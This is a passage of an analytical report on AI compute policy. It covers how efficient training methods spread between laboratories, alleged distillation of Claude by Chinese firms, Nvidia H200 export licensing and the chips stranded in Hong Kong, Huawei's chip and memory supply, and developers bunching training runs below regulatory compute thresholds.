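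If methods improve threefold a year and neither laboratory buys more chips, the small laboratory reaches the large one's starting capabilities in about 25 months. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the biggest spenders and then spread in this way. They want governments to use the interval to prepare defences.

The outcome changes if the large laboratory adopts the method only in part, or already had it:

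| What happens at the large laboratory | Small laboratory | Large laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adopts the method in full | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| It doesn't adopt the method | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| It gains only twofold, because part of the method suits weaker chips | 3 | 20 | 6.7 |
| It gains fourfold, because the method works better at scale | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| It already had an equivalent method, so it started at 30 | 3 | 30 | 10 (previously 30) |
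| It adopts the method and keeps an equally good one of its own secret | 3 | 90 | 30 |

The last two rows matter because leading American laboratories now publish little. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods developed at closed laboratories spread mainly through leaks, departing staff and independent rediscovery. Ideas therefore spread more easily from Chinese laboratories to American ones than in the other direction.

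Timing limits how far publishing a method can advance the frontier. In the cap model, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a threefold efficiency gain equals about five months of progress. A laboratory halfway through a long training run usually cannot use a new design until its next run. If a large laboratory would have found the method itself six months later, publication puts it ahead of where it would have been only for those six months, apart from anything it builds on the method in the meantime.

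### Which laboratories have adopted Chinese methods

The best-documented case is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a post-training method that DeepSeek introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a second model to judge how promising each answer is. Nvidia, which has plenty of chips, named GRPO in its 2025 technical report on the Llama-Nemotron models. Mistral described a modified version the same year in its report on Magistral, a reasoning model.

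Mistral also adopted latent attention. The files released with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 show a design very close to DeepSeek-V3's. But Mistral trained the model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, only about 50% more than the 2,048 H800s used for V3, so the method spread here between laboratories of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released eight months after V3, shrink the cache in a more conventional way.

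It is harder to tell whether Meta learned low-precision training from DeepSeek. Meta announced in April 2025 that it was using 8-bit numbers to train its largest Llama 4 model, four months after DeepSeek described training with them. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in January that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances, and the press reported that Meta had set up teams to study them. But 8-bit training methods were public by 2022 and Meta did not credit DeepSeek, so the timing only suggests that DeepSeek influenced Meta.

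The optimiser Muon first spread from the United States to China. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, introduced it in 2024. Moonshot then showed how to make it work in large models, and DeepSeek later used it for V4. A Western laboratory that trains with Muon today may be drawing on both American and Chinese work.

None of this shows that the leading closed laboratories gained much from Chinese methods. They may have adopted some without saying so, or they may already have had equivalents. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but o1 did come out before R1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicted in early 2025 that developers outside China would embrace DeepSeek's techniques and use them to build bigger models. That prediction is plausible, but the public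 record confirms it better for Nvidia than for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What American companies allege about distillation

Distillation moves capability in the opposite direction, from developers with more compute to developers with less. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and that distillation is now a common way to generate training data. American developers object when rivals use it to build competing models, which their terms of service forbid.

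In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September it extended the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table combines the February counts with the later ones in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

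| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

The other two companies were Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them the answers as Kimi's. American security agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September and said the practice dated back to 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).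 On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from its architecture, not from distillation, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote in February.

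Outsiders can't check most of this because the underlying records are private. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of staff. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Even if its exchange counts are right, they measure how much each company asked, which may be a poor guide to how much that company's models improved.

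In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, went further than the evidence then available when he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that nobody had shown evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*), and OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's outputs. Anthropic's September account supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale. But most of the forwarded requests it describes went to the weaker Opus models, and it mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or the stronger Mythos class. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to distill Fable, then gave up and turned to Opus.

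### What distillation implies for the scarcity argument

Distillation makes Chinese developers' methods look more efficient than they are, but how much more is hard to estimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes an estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked answers that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

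That comparison doesn't work for DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed only about 1% of those exchanges to DeepSeek. At the same length per exchange, that is 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own dataset. R1 also came out more than a year before Anthropic's disclosure. The Anthropic figures therefore provide little evidence about DeepSeek's best-known results, although OpenAI's accusations and the security agencies' alert cover earlier periods.

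The direct saving in compute can be roughly estimated. A finished model uses about two operations per active parameter to process a token, compared with six in training. If Claude had 370 billion active parameters (an assumption, ten times V3's number), producing 400 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of V3's pre-training run. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could have taken nearly as much compute as that run if they were as long as the earlier ones. The larger benefit is probably that the student learns from good answers without its developer repeating the research and training behind them.

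Nobody has measured that benefit, according to CNAS, because a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders don't have that data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American scores doesn't isolate the benefit either. Chinese models come closest in software and science tasks and lag in abstract reasoning, which is consistent with distillation but also with companies putting limited compute into the skills that sell. CNAS still thinks it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for these companies to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. Toner agrees that it helps but thinks it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, because it can replace only some of the steps in training a model.

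A laboratory short of chips may turn to distillation, training on the outputs of someone else's model to make up for the compute it lacks. Anthropic argues in a post that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, so export controls limit both direct training and distillation. It concedes in the same post that distillation undermines the controls.

Copying and invention have very different implications for the overhang argument. A laboratory that closes the gap by distilling a stronger model has not found a method that would take anyone past the frontier, so distillation can help a region under export controls catch up with the frontier but not pass it.

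Better evidence of how much distillation matters may come soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that American defences against distillation will affect post-training, which produces the smaller updates between major releases, before limits on foreign compute affect the large pre-training runs. If Chinese updates slow down in early 2027 while laboratories still have their chips, that would suggest distillation mattered a lot. But the defences and the compute limits arrived within months of each other, so their effects may be hard to separate.

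### Whether cheaper training lowers spending on compute

When DeepSeek's success sent technology shares down in January 2025, investors seemed to fear that efficient methods would reduce demand for chips. Whether they do depends on how much more capability developers want as it gets cheaper. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand for effective compute, so that with ε = 2 a 1% fall in its price raises the amount developers want by about 2%. If methods become three times as efficient and chip prices stay the same, spending on compute changes by a factor of

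3^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, spending falls by 42%. With ε = 1 it doesn't change, and with ε = 1.5 it rises by 73%. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound. When the rebound raises total use of the input, as it does here for any ε above 1, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

Spending has risen as methods improved. Pilz and colleagues cite training costs of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Effective compute would have become about 66 times cheaper over those three years if methods improved threefold a year and compute per dollar 1.35-fold a year. If this drop in cost were the only reason spending rose roughly 22-fold, ε would be about 1.7. But investors also became more confident that large models would pay off, which would have raised spending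 at any price, so ε is probably lower and could be below 1.

Demand also depends on what the model is for. Pilz and colleagues describe tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The developer of such a model has little reason to spend its savings on a better one, so spending falls and smaller developers catch up. General models seem far from such a ceiling, and their developers compete to have the best one, so each has a reason to put any savings into a larger training run.

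Efficient methods therefore seem more likely than not to raise total spending on compute. Under an export control, this favours unrestricted laboratories, which can buy more chips to use with the new methods while restricted ones can't. Under a cap on single training runs, better methods would make chips more valuable for experiments and for running models, so companies would keep buying them. That would push hardware growth during the cap, h, towards the upper end of the range and lead to a larger step when the cap ends.

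## When restricted developers gain large amounts of compute

Chinese laboratories developed their efficient methods while they were short of chips. A common worry about export controls is that if the shortage ended suddenly, these laboratories would use those methods at full scale and advance rapidly.

Kimi K2 Thinking gives an idea of how large such a leap could be. It seems to have used a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and got about three times as much from each FLOP. At the cap model's pace, raising Moonshot's compute to OpenAI's level would be worth about a year of frontier progress, and its better methods would add another five months. The year would be catch-up, because without export controls Moonshot could already have bought those chips, if it could pay for them. Only the five months would put it ahead of OpenAI, and that estimate is probably too high, since part of the threefold advantage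 may come from distillation or from methods that suit weak chips.

### What a leap needs

To make a jump, a laboratory would need enough chips for a training run far larger than its previous ones. Nvidia's H200, the best chip the United States has licensed for sale to China, does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. At 40% of its top speed, one H200 performs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months. A three-month run on 10,000 of them would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly six times the estimated pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4. A run on 100,000 would use about 6 × 10²⁶, slightly more than Grok 4. Laboratories rarely put all their chips into one run, though. If a laboratory with 100,000 H200s used a fifth of them for its final run, that run would be about 12 times the size of V4's.

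The chips also need working software. Chinese developers already write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so software is no obstacle with Nvidia hardware, but it is a serious one with Chinese chips.

Whether there is enough power for the chips depends on where they are. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need roughly 140 megawatts. Mainland China should be able to supply that. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a forum post, notes that China has much more generating capacity for AI data centres than the United States.

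Finally, the laboratory needs time to install and test the chips, train a model for about three months and then do post-training. Even if a data centre were ready, the new model would probably appear at least half a year after the chips arrived, and later if the laboratory did an intermediate run first.

### The H200 sales that mostly didn't happen

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Before that, the best chip Chinese firms could lawfully buy was the much slower H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, exporters had to show that they were not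 taking production capacity from American buyers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. A 25% tariff applied when the chips entered the country for testing, which made it in effect an export fee.

The United States approved ten buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China then kept most of the chips out. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. China published no formal ban, so it could loosen or tighten the block. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite reports that Beijing sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a 70:30 ratio.

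In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. The companies were to run their finished models on Chinese chips where possible. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

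By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small numbers by indirect routes. Demand was still strong, and at the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, triple the price a year earlier. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

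The 600,000 H200s said to be in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, about a tenth of the price of Nvidia's newer B300. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 96,000. Either Nvidia sold most of the stock in earlier quarters, or it still owns some of it, or the two sources were wrong about the size.

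The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether restricted developers would make a sudden jump. Perhaps only a few tens of thousands of chips reached the mainland, and any model trained on the August deliveries would come out in early 2027 at the earliest. The two companies named as the first recipients are also rich conglomerates that already had many Nvidia chips, and neither is the laboratory best known for doing more with less compute.

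The stock of chips in Hong Kong is still the closest thing to a literal hardware overhang that export policy has produced, and Beijing is now mainly responsible for keeping it idle. If the ten approved buyers split the stock equally, each would get 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run about 37 times the size of V4's pre-training in three months. Mint reported in early December that China could let the chips in gradually to ease its shortage. That would spread the gain over many months.

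### How much compute full sales would have added

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. The January rule allowed sales equal to half of those 1.7 million, or 850,000 chips. Adding AMD's comparable MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If the government licensed every type of chip that met the rule's technical limits, the total could reach 2.3 million.

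The effect of 890,000 chips would have depended on how many China could make itself. CNAS assumed China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the average of two forecasts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that exports could reach a million chips and that Chinese output would be about a quarter of that. Epoch AI has since published a much higher estimate of Chinese production, counting Huawei alone.

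| Basis of the comparison | Possible H200 sales | Chinese output in 2026 | Sales relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 times |
| IFP | Up to 1 million | About 250,000 (implied) | About 4 times |
| CNAS's sales with Epoch AI's output | 890,000 | 880,000 | About the same |

Full sales would thus have doubled to quintupled the new compute available to Chinese firms in 2026, not counting smuggled and rented chips. A doubling seems most likely, because Epoch AI's figure is the most recent and best documented of the three. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concluded that sales on this scale would seriously boost China's most advanced AI models.

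Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so 890,000 H200s are about two weeks of its output. CNAS observes that the American lead would keep widening if exports stayed fixed while American compute tripled each year. But 890,000 H200s are also nearly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. One Chinese company with a large share of them could have trained a model close to the American frontier, even though China as a whole would have remained far behind in compute.

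Unlimited H200 sales could also have changed the balance of compute between the United States and China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would have cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. Cutting it to 1.2 would have required sales many times larger than the January rule allowed.

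Selling chips to China would also have left fewer for other buyers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses the same production process for the H200 as for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. Its chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. A leap in China would therefore have slightly slowed growth elsewhere. Likewise, the H200s sitting idle in Hong Kong took up capacity that could have made chips that were put to use.

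### Huawei's output

Chinese-made chips offer a slower way out of the shortage. Huawei, a telecommunications company blacklisted by the United States, designs the most powerful ones, called Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much as the 950 on the 4-bit numbers often used to run models. Huawei's total for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

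*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considered a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. The paper forecast that Huawei's computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, would still fall from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. So far the share has followed that path, although Huawei will probably make fewer chips in 2026 than the 2 million the paper assumed.

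Huawei is held back mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside an AI processor to keep it supplied with data. Three companies outside China (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all HBM, and the United States restricts its sale to China. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips probably comes from. The last column converts its figures to H100-equivalents, at about 0.5 for each Ascend 950 and 0.8 for each older 910C.

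| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more ordinary Chinese memory | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on Chinese HBM, and the true share may be lower. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its HBM supplier. According to Mint, the leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

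Huawei's 950PR is a good example of induced innovation, as happened with cotton. Huawei couldn't get enough of the best memory, so it designed the chip around an inferior type that it could get in quantity. The chip has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei aims it at prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input before it starts to answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but moves less data. The chip is much less useful for training. Using the inferior memory helps explain why Chinese output in 2026 beat the CNAS estimate, which rested partly on a forecast that HBM supply would limit Huawei to 300,000 chips.

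Chinese HBM production should grow quickly from this low base. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying 11 by nine gives a 99-fold gap, so with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would still produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable HBM as China makes would raise that to about 11%.

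The processors come increasingly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. American rules keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to last until 2030. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to go from blank silicon to finished product, compared with about three months for a similar TSMC chip. Huawei is building its own factories to try to get round SMIC's limits. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, some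 of them to copy.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September 2026 that the company would soon link up to 100,000 Ascend chips in one cluster. Huawei also moved the launch of its next flagship, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and says each new generation will roughly double the computing power of the last. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If these forecasts are right, domestic production will increase Chinese laboratories' compute steadily and seems unlikely to produce a sudden jump before the end of the decade.

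### Training DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

Chinese chips are already useful for running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash for its customers on Ascend 950s. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, presents this as proof that domestic hardware can support advanced AI services. That may well be true, but training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for months, and a fault or delay in one can hold up the rest.

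DeepSeek's first attempts to train on Huawei chips seem to have gone badly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in September 2025 that the chips had delayed the training of its next model, presumably V4. Some progress followed in June 2026, when the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4's 1.6-trillion-parameter version on Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team used about 1,000 chips, which on paper have the computing rate of about 800 H100s, less than half that of the cluster that trained V3 in 2024. Post-training is also less demanding than pre-training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

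Much of the difficulty is software. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is much less mature, so programs use less of each chip's theoretical speed. DeepSeek and Huawei have been working on this together. According to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*, around the end of September they released programming libraries for Ascend chips and described a system of 128 Ascend 950s designed to work as a unit.

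The real test is V5, DeepSeek's next flagship. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a 3 November report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek planned to train it on Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for the run and expects full training to start in 2027. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times later in November said training was already under way. Both accounts of the timing could be right if DeepSeek began with smaller trial runs. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources.

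The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Their combined rated speed equals that of about 80,000 H100s. At 40% of that speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, as much as Grok 4's training run and 50 times V4's pre-training. DeepSeek will probably fall short of this. It intends the chips for running models, immature software would probably keep them well below 40%, and 160,000 is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. In November DeepSeek was so short of compute that it limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free chips for training.

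If V5 turns out well, it will show that developers can train a large model mainly on Chinese chips, but not that such chips are plentiful. Alibaba is attempting something similar, training its next Qwen models on chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head.

### Chips and memory bought in advance

Chinese firms have reduced the effect of each round of restrictions by buying chips in advance. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. In an earlier case, DeepSeek built its A100 cluster before the first controls.

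Huawei did the same with parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that 13 million stacks of HBM had entered China, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and that 11.4 million of those stacks came directly from Samsung. Huawei also obtained nearly 3 million processors made by TSMC, apparently using the Chinese company Sophgo as a front. CNAS cites that case as a warning about how easily a blacklisted firm can buy through an intermediary.

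Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, so judging it by its first year or two is misleading, because models released in that time run on chips from before the restriction. Nearly 40% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output comes from 910Cs, whose memory came from stockpiles and smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026, just as new American rules make it harder to rent chips abroad. The shortage could therefore be worse in 2027 than in any year since the controls began.

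The laboratories known for efficiency are also the most exposed to a chip shortage. Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no other large business to pay for chips, and Mint reports that they have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A long shortage could put some of them out of business before any jump happened, and their engineers might then move to the conglomerates or abroad.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

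Even without a jump in the next few years, export controls could cause one later if they led China to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have built. Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, called the latest restrictions a possible "accelerator" for domestic chips in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that China should stay dependent on American technology. Others reply that Beijing decided long ago to build its own chip industry. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) says the Chinese government has given chip self-sufficiency top priority "for many years", and IFP expects China to build up its chip industry whatever American policy is.

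The H200 episode supports the second view. When the United States reopened sales, Beijing turned most of the chips away and told firms to buy Chinese ones. Tang and Tran conclude that the reopening did not alter China's push for its own chips, and that H200s would at most fill the gap until domestic supply grew. But by January 2026 the controls had been in force for more than three years, and a government that has been cut off once has reason not to rely on the same supplier again. China might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia if the United States had never imposed the controls.

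The two sides also tend to talk about different actors, the government and companies. The government's goal may have stayed the same, but companies kept buying Nvidia chips for training as long as they could. Only the loss of foreign chips made DeepSeek write software for Ascend and Tencent plan much higher spending on Chinese processors. Huawei had lacked this kind of work from other companies, and it will be hard to undo, since a laboratory that has rewritten its programs for Ascend has less reason to return to foreign chips. But Beijing's import block also pushes companies toward Chinese chips, so American controls may now add little.

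Extra demand can't speed up Chinese chip production much in the near term. Huawei already sells far fewer chips than Chinese firms want because it can't get enough memory and chipmaking equipment, both of which the United States also restricts. More orders fund research and new factories, but these take years to increase output. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks that tighter controls could bring forward China's timetable, but that progress will "take a while".

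Forecasts of China's market share make the acceleration look larger than it is. Mint cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share can rise because imports fall. If Chinese makers' supply grew from 40 units to 45 while imports fell from 60 to 5, their share would rise from 40% to 90% even though China would get half as many chips. UBS probably expects domestic output to grow far more than that, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether China will have more compute than it would have had without controls.

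For that to happen, Chinese factories would have to make up for every foreign chip the controls keep out, and in 2026 they are far from doing so. Huawei's entire output, much of it built with foreign memory, is about equal to the H200s that a single American rule would have let in. Those H200s are a small part of what Chinese firms would buy from Nvidia in an open market.

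## Training runs sized to stay below a legal threshold

A developer that cannot get enough chips has to train a smaller model, but one with plenty of chips may also choose a smaller run to stay below a legal threshold and avoid the duties that come with a larger one. In economics, a notch is a point where a slight increase in size brings a sudden extra cost. Economists expect notches to cause bunching, an excess of cases just below the line and a shortage just above it. AI developers that bunch would be holding back capability that they could release quickly if a government repealed or raised the threshold.

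### When shrinking a run pays

The developer weighs the cost of compliance, K, against what it loses by training a smaller model. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same value to a model, and that without the law the developer would choose a run x times the size of the threshold. If P is the price of a run exactly at the threshold, the preferred run costs xP. Cutting it down to the threshold saves (x − 1)P in compute and loses xP × ln x in value, so the developer shrinks the run if

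K > P × (x ln x − x + 1)

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* quotes a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $7–10 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP $70–100 million. Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4 gives about the same price per FLOP. The table uses $10 million and $100 million for P and shows the largest planned run, as a multiple of the threshold, that a developer would cut down to stay below it.

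| Cost of compliance | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| $5 million | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| $10 million | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |

There seems to be no reliable public figure for K, which includes testing, staff, lawyers, delays and the risk of fines. It is probably low for the largest companies. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them adds little work. These companies also lose more by shrinking a training run than the formula allows for, because a model slightly worse than a rival's may be worth much less. Heim and Koessler similarly consider compute thresholds hard to evade because a smaller run usually produces a weaker model.

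Mid-sized developers whose next model would land slightly above a legal threshold are the most likely to shrink a training run to stay below it. Crossing the threshold adds more obligations for those that release their models openly, because the EU exempts free and open-source models from several documentation duties only until they count as posing systemic risk.

### French firms and treaty cruisers

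The best-known measurement of firms bunching just below a regulatory threshold comes from France, where many labour laws applied only to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms had to set up a works council and a safety committee, share profits and draw up a formal plan before large redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, about 400 manufacturers had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. The researchers estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

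Part of the pile-up may come from how firms report their size. Economists at INSEE, the French statistics office, found a much smaller pile-up in payroll records than in tax returns, so some firms probably reported fewer employees than they had or counted them differently. AI developers estimate their own compute, so they have similar room to underreport it or count it differently.

A limit on size can become a target, as it did for warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches. Most cruisers of the First World War had been far smaller, but within a few years of the treaty Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy were all building ships of about 10,000 tons. Some navies quietly exceeded the limit. Others worked hard to save weight, and the first American ships came out about 900 tons under it.

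A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, restricted the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns. Japan then built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, on mountings designed to take 8-inch guns later. The treaties expired at the end of 1936, and Japan installed the larger guns in 1939 and 1940. The United States began building cruisers of about 13,600 tons in 1941. Battleships grew more, from the treaty limit of 35,000 tons to about 64,000 for Japan's Yamato, begun in 1937.

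That large jump was probably catch-up. Britain had designed ships of about 48,000 tons in 1921, before the treaty stopped them, and fifteen more years of competition would have produced larger ones. The approach of war also explains much of the growth after 1936. The Mogami class is the closest parallel to a stored-up jump in AI, because its designers prepared the larger version while the limit still held. But the treaties were caps, so a navy could not lawfully build a bigger cruiser, whereas an AI developer can lawfully exceed a threshold if it meets the additional requirements.

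### What the laws trigger and what they count

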